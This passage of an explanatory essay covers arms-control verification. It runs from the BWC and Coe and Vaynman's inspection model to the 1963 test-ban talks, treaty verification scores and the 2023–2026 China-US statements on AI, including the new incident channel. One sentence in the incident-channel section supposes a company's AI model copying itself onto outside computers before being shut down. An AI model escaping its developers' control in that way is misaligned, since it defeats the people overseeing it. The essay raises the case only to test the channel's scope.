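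Trade records are even more promising, since UNSCOM used them to catch Iraq. A system could estimate how much growth medium a country's hospitals and vaccine plants need, and flag purchases far beyond that. It would need data from customs agencies and private suppliers, which the BWC's secretariat has no power to demand.

AI could help judge whether an outbreak spread naturally by comparing cases with weather, travel patterns and the genomes of known strains. Meselson's team did a version of this by hand for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. But better analysis does not help while a government withholds the evidence, as the Soviet government did in that case.

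Because violations are rare, most alarms from even a very accurate system would be false. Suppose it monitored 10,000 laboratories and plants, five of which were doing weapons work, and it caught all five but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest. It would produce about 105 alerts, only five of them correct. Inspectors could sort through a hundred alerts in a year or two, but the treaty has none, so each alert would become a diplomatic question that the suspected government could decline to answer.

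A system trained on public information would also have far more data on American laboratories than on Russian or North Korean ones, so it might produce more alerts about the United States, which proposed it. Russia and China would hardly trust a model trained by an American company, and the United States would not trust a Chinese one. Governments could jointly choose the data and test the system on invented cases before using it, but that would take the same sort of negotiation that has occupied the working group since 2023.

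### Biology or politics

The history partly supports the view that a ban on biological weapons can't be verified. VEREX found no decisive measure, and UNSCOM needed more than four years to prove what Iraq had done, even though Iraq had been defeated. Meyer told Sputnik Brasil that a brewery or a cheese factory could be used to make a biological weapon. Small teams making short visits under the 2001 draft would probably have missed a country that cheated carefully.

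But governments also rejected measures that biology does not make difficult. They could have made the yearly reports compulsory, hired staff to read them, and kept complaints about violations from being subject to the Security Council veto. The British draft gave the Secretary-General the power to investigate attacks, but the American and Soviet governments removed it, even though an attack leaves evidence in patients, samples and the location of cases. If biology had been the only obstacle, the treaty would probably have these weaker tools and lack only routine inspections.

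Iraq is also evidence against the purely technical explanation, since inspectors with enough power did eventually establish that it had made biological weapons. The Soviet Union refused inspectors for missiles too until the late 1980s, even though missiles are large enough to count.

Many European governments did want verification, and the Clinton administration supported the talks on a verification protocol, though without much energy. The refusals came mainly from states with something to protect. The United States had biodefence secrets and a large drug industry, and the Soviet Union had an illegal weapons programme. Biology influenced their choices by making inspections less likely to catch a rival cheating and more likely to expose legitimate secrets. If better tools changed those odds, an American government might reconsider, but a government hiding a weapons programme would only have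 another reason to refuse.

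## Why can some weapons be inspected more easily than others?

Inspectors who come to look for banned weapons also see things unrelated to the ban. American drug companies and biodefence officials disliked the BWC protocol partly for this reason. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the same worry has prevented a large share of other arms control.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, both political scientists, asked why governments so rarely let their rivals inspect wherever they like. Weapons are expensive, and two rivals that both build them often end up about as strong relative to each other as before, so an agreement to build fewer would save both of them money. The usual explanation for the lack of such agreements is that each side fears the other will cheat, a fear that unrestricted inspections could end.

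### What inspectors learn by accident

In one model of arms control, one state can build a new weapon in secret, and another can watch it and respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. Without an agreement, the first state builds the weapon because a stronger state gets better terms in any dispute, and the response harms both states. An agreement avoids that harm, so the second state can offer concessions in return for restraint and still be better off.

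Let *S* be the most it can offer while still gaining from the agreement itself. A state that cheats spends *k* on a weapons programme, which succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*. Success becomes known at once, since a new weapon is no use in bargaining if nobody knows about it. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the watching state notices it with probability *τ*. In both cases the concessions stop. *W* is what the cheat can expect once it has the weapon, *V* is what it can expect if the agreement collapses before then, and *δ*, slightly below 1, is the weight it gives to the next period. Cheating does not pay as long as

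*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

A state that considers cheating weighs the concessions it can expect to lose against what it can expect to gain from the weapon, less the weapon's cost. A weapon that is quick to build or very powerful therefore needs closer watching. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less watching than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb makes less difference when states are already allowed a hundred.

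Satellites and spies sometimes make *τ* high enough by themselves. Otherwise, the state has to admit inspectors or report on itself, and what its rival learns may also help the rival win a war. If the rival learns enough, attacking becomes more attractive than keeping the agreement. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, an agreement is possible only if checking compliance requires no more openness than the inspected state can safely allow. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both states can arm.

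The model implies that if inspectors could learn whether a state was complying and nothing else, an agreement would always be possible, even over a weapon powerful enough to decide a war. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would be in the same position as if there were no agreement, because its rival would know it was building the weapon and respond as well as it could. Neither side would therefore lose anything by trying an agreement first.

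Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 20 by cheating if nobody notices and loses 30 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 20(1 − *p*) − 30*p* on average, which falls to zero at *p* = 20/(20 + 30) = 0.4, so inspections need at least a 40% chance of detecting cheating. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 to the inspected state. At missile silos, inspections that reach 0.4 expose secrets worth 4, so the state still gains 6 by signing. At dual-use laboratories, which have both peaceful and military uses, inspectors have to see much more to reach 0.4, and they expose secrets worth 15. The state would lose 5 by signing, so it refuses even if it never meant to cheat. A heavier penalty would help. If the state lost 80 when caught, a detection chance of 0.2 would be enough and inspectors could see less.

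Between the world wars, the British Admiralty thought foreigners could count its battleships without visiting them, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors. Armies and air forces were harder to count, because conscripts and airliners could quickly be mobilised for war, so France insisted on inspections. British officials refused, partly because Britain's stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level". If French inspectors had found this out, France would have stopped relying on Britain's promise to help defend it.

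Saddam Hussein had a more personal reason to keep inspectors out. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide a laboratory. Inspections could therefore expose his security arrangements while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, whose research Coe and Vaynman use, found no evidence for the more common explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was still armed. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried about inspectors showing Iran where Iraq was vulnerable, which is also a fear of exposure.

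The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military secrets can also ease. In the talks on the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled for narrower access, with a sensor at the Soviet factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

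The theory does not easily explain that change of mind. Soviet missile factories held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, so the change came partly from new leaders in Moscow judging the danger differently. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role. She argues that changes of leader and social unrest can lead rivals that expect deception to take a calculated risk on intrusive inspections.

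The same inspection is usually more damaging to a closed state than to an open one, because it reveals more that was secret. Inspectors learn little that they could not have read in a country where private firms own the sites and newspapers report on the economy. But if the army owns the factories and the government conceals corruption and dissent, a visit may expose all of this. An authoritarian government that refuses inspections may therefore have no banned weapons and only want to protect its other secrets, though one that is cheating can give the same excuse.

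### Silos, chemical plants, laboratories and data centres

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares data centres with missile silos and biotechnology. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, borrows two variables from Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions need the same production methods, how their owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need more access. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, the same access exposes more of the unrelated secrets kept near the technology.

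| Site | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is the technology used? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes, since about 1970 | Narrowly, for nuclear attack and space launches | Limits checked by satellite, with inspectors added later |
| Chemical plants | Often not from outside, though samples help | Narrowly by armies, very widely by industry | A ban with inspectors and rules to protect trade secrets |
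| Biology laboratories | Rarely | Very widely, in medicine, farming and industry | A ban without inspectors |
| AI data centres | The building is easy to find, but its work is hard to see | Very widely, by companies and increasingly by armed forces | No treaty limits |

Chemical plants look almost as hard to inspect as laboratories. The chemical industry is widespread, and its companies pressed for limits on what CWC inspectors could see. But chemical weapons belong to specialised military units, so inspectors rarely need to look into the rest of an army. And if they find certain banned substances, such as sarin, in a pesticide plant, they don't need to ask what the substance is for. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

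A technology can become easier or harder to inspect over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and wanted inspectors at launch sites, because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and pads as the missiles. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads, and the two governments agreed to the SALT limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between the rockets and the missiles. Both changes happened in the same few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

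Spacecraft became harder to inspect for weapons. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but doesn't provide for inspections there, because American officials were confident they would notice a Soviet violation. A decade later, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, which made it harder to tell whether a craft was a weapon. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without an agreement.

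Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 kinds of weapons technology in this way. Five were both widely used and hard to distinguish from their civilian counterparts, at least in recent decades: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and spacecraft. Of these, only biotechnology came under an agreement, the ban on biological weapons, which nobody could verify. This pattern fits their theory, but it rests on only five cases, which they classified themselves. They expect AI to join the group, because the purpose of a military AI system is hidden in its code and no government will show its code to a rival.

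Daley is more hopeful, because his agreement would cover the training of large models rather than their military use. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips in one or more large installations that need power and cooling. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a ban on producing nuclear bomb material is much easier to check than a ban on weaponizing it. Producing the material takes large, slow plants, while turning it into a weapon is quick and can pass for ordinary explosives testing at any of a country's military bases.

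Governments can also avoid having to distinguish civilian from military use by limiting both. Coe and Vaynman remark that the powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but ruinously expensive. A cap on all very large AI training runs would work the same way. Inspectors would have to measure a run's size but not determine its purpose, and countries would lose whatever the forbidden models might have done for medicine or business.

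### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 a ban on all nuclear tests appeared to depend on whether foreigners could inspect the Soviet Union three or seven times a year. Instruments could detect most underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. Soviet officials suspected spying. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Americans considered unverified promises to disarm empty, while Soviet officials thought inspections without disarmament were close to espionage.

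Time's *World test ban chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections, compared with the 20 the United States suggested. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961, and Nikita Khrushchev renewed it in December 1962, at two or three inspections a year.

The number of inspections the United States demanded each year came from a rule of thumb. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained that the United States had wanted one inspection for every five unexplained tremors. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists expected more, so the demand could rise to 20. Better instruments then reduced it to between eight and ten, and by February 1963 to seven. Seismologists could predict how many tremors would go unexplained, but seismology gave no reason to inspect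 one in five rather than some other share.

Khrushchev also seems to have believed that the Americans had accepted his number of inspections. Arthur Dean, their negotiator, had met the Soviet deputy foreign minister in New York, and the two men disagreed about what Dean had said. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) told Khrushchev that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten inspections, not two to four. But according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, a Soviet contact insisted that Khrushchev was convinced three would satisfy Washington. If so, he would have seen the American demand for seven as a broken promise.

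Some American officials looked for a way around the dispute over the number of inspections. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Jerome Wiesner told Kennedy that the government had considered accepting five or six. He also noted that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in Kamchatka and the Kurile Islands, remote areas with few military secrets. Extra inspections there would raise the chance of detecting a secret test while exposing little more. Wiesner suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles alone, or three for the Kuriles and southern Kamchatka. He estimated that this would deter secret tests about as well as five or six inspections anywhere in the country.

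On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would permit no inspections at all, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. Within ten days, the negotiators agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where no inspectors were needed. The ban did not cover underground tests, which continued for three more decades.

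A compromise of five inspections a year might not have saved the wider test ban. Wiesner was not sure that the Soviet government wanted one. Many American officers and weapons scientists did not want one either, and Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later recalled the military arguing that the Soviets could cheat by testing behind the moon. Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support even for the limited treaty partly by promising extensive underground testing.

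### How much checking is enough?

Scientists could estimate how large a secret explosion might escape notice, but Kennedy had to decide how much risk to accept. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014), Edward Ifft, a former American arms negotiator, distinguishes between monitoring, which generally means gathering the information, and verification, which is a judgment "made at the political level".

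Nancy Gallagher followed this judgment through 35 years of talks on nuclear testing in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). She found that governments agreed on checks when the key people at home and abroad wanted an accord and thought workable checks would not cost too much. People who did not want an accord used the real difficulties of checking to block it. For example, a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley notes that the method's usefulness depended on geology, construction and whether anything else gave the test away. Opponents of a ban could assume each time that all these conditions favored the cheat.

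Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not a priority, even if it could be satisfactorily verified. Better seismometers would not have changed those officials' position. In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) studied the talks from 1982 to 1990 on how to check two testing treaties that both superpowers had observed since 1977 without ratifying them. They also found that technical arguments served a political agenda, though the talks did produce better procedures and change attitudes about Soviet compliance.

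New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* traces the United States' rough standard for verification to the negotiator Paul Nitze, who said in the 1980s that verification was effective if it revealed any "militarily significant" violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. James Baker, as secretary of state, added that it should also reveal patterns of smaller violations. This standard is more sensible than demanding certainty, but officials still have to decide what is significant and how much time they need, so a government that dislikes a treaty can make both requirements impossible to meet.

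### What the treaties allow

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. It came out of a two-day event in April 2026, when about 60 researchers, students and arms-control professionals analysed Uppsala University's data on past agreements. The score combines six factors, including how many checks an agreement provides, how deep inspectors can go and whether visits happen automatically. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.82 and the BWC 18.82.

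Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than other agreements, though the BWC is an obvious exception. The team attributes the highest scores to symmetry, since Washington and Moscow were each able to demand strong checks from the other and had reason to do so. The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation well, because inspectors went only to Iran.

The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. The team chose the weights, giving the most to the number of checks and the depth of access, and its online tool lets users change them and see how the ranking changes. Some results are odd. For example, the Antarctic Treaty scores 17.35, slightly below the BWC, even though it lets members' observers enter any station at any time and the BWC has no inspectors. The scores also measure what a treaty's text provides for, not how it was carried out, so New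 START loses no points for the years when Russia refused inspections.

Wan and colleagues sorted 128 agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Not all the others provide for inspections, since under some of them governments only report on themselves or consult each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 verification provisions in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution did the inspecting 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties.

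An institution can ease the trade-off by telling members only whether a state is complying. This works only if the inspected state believes that rivals have not infiltrated the institution, and Iraq had good reason to suspect that they had infiltrated UNSCOM. Institutions also used cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a similar AI inspectorate that would rely first on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup.

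### Where AI differs

A missile has a physical location, and inspectors can watch a crew cut it up. A trained AI model is a file that can be copied, so if a state copies a forbidden model before inspectors shut down the data centre, the shutdown achieves very little. Daley argues that detection after the copying gives a rival information but no warning. In the invented example above, the 0.4 chance of detection would have to be the chance of detection before training ended, and training could take only months. The unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk, by contrast, was visible to satellites for years.

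What counts as dangerous also changes faster with AI. A warhead count can remain a useful measure for decades, but a limit on training compute becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. Models can also gain abilities by using more computing power when they answer, which involves no new training run to declare. Governments would have to keep revising the rules, and past experience suggests this could be slow. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods for verifying the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult, since international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million.

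AI also makes the trade-off less stable. Software that can detect a forbidden training run from records of power and chip use can also reveal from those records how a rival's laboratories operate and how quickly it could mobilise its computers. As the software improves, a cautious government will hand over less data, so its rival becomes less certain and asks for more. Daley worries that better monitoring tools could leave less room for agreement, and he doubts that anyone has yet shown how to separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it when the adversary is another state.

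The hardest difference to assess is how much a state could gain by cheating. Cold War limits depended partly on neither side being able to disarm the other, so a few hidden missiles would have made little difference. If a lead in AI became permanent, cheating could be worth far more. If the gain in the example rises from 20 to 270 and the penalty stays at 30, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 0.4 to 0.9. Daley thinks a leader who expected such a monopoly would have little reason to accept monitoring.

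In Coe and Vaynman's model, the leading state could still accept an agreement if the other side offered concessions worth as much as the lead. But the model assumes that both sides agree on what arming would bring, and nobody knows what an AI race would bring. If American and Chinese leaders each expected to win, no concessions could satisfy both, however discreet the inspectors were. Limited monitoring is more plausible while neither government is confident that a lead would last.

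## What have China, the United States and others agreed on AI so far?

China and the United States have each accepted several statements on AI since 2023, some with dozens of other governments and some only with each other. None of these statements is legally binding, and none gives outsiders a way to check whether a government complies. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, but neither China nor Russia has signed it, and the United States has signed without ratifying.

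| Agreement | Who accepted it | Binding in law? | What it requires | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | No | Cooperation on understanding the risks of frontier models | No provision |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | China and the United States | No, and no joint text | Nothing beyond the meeting | Nothing to check |
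| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 21 signatories by June 2026, including the EU and the United States | Yes, for those that ratify once it is in force | AI use that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Parties report to each other |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | China and the United States | No, and each side published its own account | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No provision |
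| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | No | Open, inclusive and safe AI, in general terms | No provision |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | UN General Assembly, without a vote | No duties for states | A yearly expert report and a yearly meeting | The panel does not judge states |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including China and the United States | No | Voluntary cooperation | No provision |
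| Washington summit, September 2026 | China and the United States | No, and each side published its own text | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | No provision |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Outside testers, where signers admit them |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | China and the United States, by the American account | No, and no known text | Human involvement in major military action | No provision |
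| Autonomous weapons talks, November 2026 | 128 states, including China, Russia and the United States | No | Two more years of discussion | Nothing to check yet |

### Vague promises, 2023 to early 2026

Britain invited China, but not Russia, to the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over the objections of some British politicians. In the Bletchley Declaration, the attending governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand the risks. The next day Britain, the United States and several other governments agreed with leading companies on testing new models, without China. At a follow-up summit in Seoul six months later, ministers promised to work out at what point the risks from a model become severe. Chinese officials attended, but China did not sign the ministers'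 statement.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. The two governments did support each other's resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly that year. The American resolution called for safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one called for help to poorer countries. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding.

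Biden and Xi made the most specific promise of this period when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment for their own arsenals in 2022, so China's agreement was new. The promise is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word, since neither leader was planning to hand the decision to a machine. It could become more demanding if generals later want faster responses than people can manage. No satellite could show whether a person was still in control, and a person might formally decide while relying entirely on software that had filtered the warnings and recommended a launch.

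China and the United States have been most willing to sign AI agreements that require little of them. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States resumed signing a year later in New Delhi, where it joined China and more than 80 other countries in a declaration that relied on voluntary measures.

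### Scientists without inspectors

The General Assembly created two UN bodies on AI in August 2025, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and others. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The experts have no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, and their reports may not tell governments what to do.

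In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. China and Russia voted in favour, but they gave up little by doing so, because the panel can't require anything of them. The United States objected to the UN having such a role at all, and an American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority.

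### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the first two meetings. The concrete measures came from the Washington meeting.

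Officials prepared them in New York on 20 September, when the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng for trade talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, with no details. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

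Trump and Xi disagreed publicly about AI before they agreed on anything. On 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026), which suggested that he still opposed new safeguards. Xi told his hosts that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Late the next night the American government published a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own statement on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. On AI they match almost word for word, so officials had evidently agreed on the wording together. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a two-way channel for incidents, and a further exchange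 in the autumn ("by" November in the American text, "in" November in the Chinese).

China and the United States differed on what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout, as does *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people, but Trump applies it to AI in general, so the American name for the dialogue does not limit it to such systems. The mismatch is harmless in itself, but it is a reason to be cautious about later agreements that only one of the two governments has described.

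ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported China's statement that the two governments would also sign a memorandum on improving crisis communications between their militaries. It described the one-page Chinese text as light on details. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though an accident with a military AI system might well involve both.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If a model at a Chinese company copied itself onto outside computers and the company shut down the copies within an hour, Chinese officials could reasonably decide that this was a domestic matter, or that a warning would reveal too much to the Americans about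 what the company could build. American officials would have the same choice if it happened in California.

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union later settled what the hotline was for, agreeing in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The AI channel has no such rule yet. A channel can work without trust or inspectors, but only if both sides answer, and China has ignored existing lines when it was angry. The Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

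### What is the dialogue for?

American and Chinese officials took different positions on the dialogue within a month. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control", Stan reported. The Chinese government was warmer, calling the talks an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)), which is more or less what Kratsios had ruled out. It remains unclear whether China itself would accept binding rules.

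In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a more modest programme. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and warned against illusions about their differences. Sharing test methods might be the most useful part, because a government can learn how to find a dangerous ability in a model without revealing its own models. But neither side would have to test anything or act on the results.

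A week later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that official statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. But neither the Chinese report of their meeting nor the published account of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the round. Either way, other countries would learn little about what the dialogue has done.

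### Who says what about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

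The Chinese account does not go as far. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It does not mention military decisions, and it presents this as Xi's proposal rather than an agreement between the leaders. Trump was vaguer still, saying that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

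Neither government is known to have published a text of the military understanding, and neither has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted more than a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This makes it weaker than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, which covered much less but appeared in both governments' official accounts. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but if China later acted differently, American officials would have no Chinese statement to cite.

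Bessent's own phrases also suggest two different rules. Requiring human involvement in "any" military decision would rule out much of what armed forces already do. Some ships, for example, carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about "major" operations would allow these guns. The narrower reading is more likely, since American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not require a person to approve every shot. The narrower promise would be easy to keep, because no government is known to want software that starts a war by itself. It would probably allow the harder cases, such as swarms of drones that choose their own targets within an operation a general has approved.

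Russia did not join the understanding. Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same day, and the three issued a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but gave no date. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the other subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts, but does not list AI. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

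### Chips before the summit, trade after it

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent the use of chips they could not legally import. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that Chinese buyers could get under licence, Bessent said, and few were ordering it because China was building its own. Spying allegations involving Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry called groundless, added to the tension.

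Bessent argued that this rivalry did not affect the military understanding. He also said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were using in cyberattacks. He may be right about the understanding when the promise is only to keep a person involved, since a government gives up no computing power by making it. But a limit on how capable models may become would require the United States to give up part of the lead that Bessent wants to protect, and China would suspect that the limit was meant to keep it behind.

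Trump also remained opposed to regulation, warning in Shenzhen that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He had said much the same in September, when he agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add other guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. An incident channel is compatible with this position because it takes effect only after something has gone wrong and doesn't restrict companies before then.

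Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably take up most of the meeting, because the two countries still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The two governments could also use the meeting to say who will run the incident channel and what it is for. Xinhua reported that they have agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, but did not say whether the plan would cover AI. A G20 agreement on AI rules is much less likely, because the United States, which is hosting the summit, has asked the group not to govern AI.

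### Agreements without the two largest powers

France sought agreement among a smaller group. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing where appropriate and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call still has some reach inside the United States, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft can open their models to testers without waiting for the US government. It will have no comparable reach in China unless Chinese developers sign too.

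Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on all countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot require governments to negotiate one. His deadline looks very ambitious, because the United States opposed even the General Assembly's panel of scientists, which has no powers over anyone.

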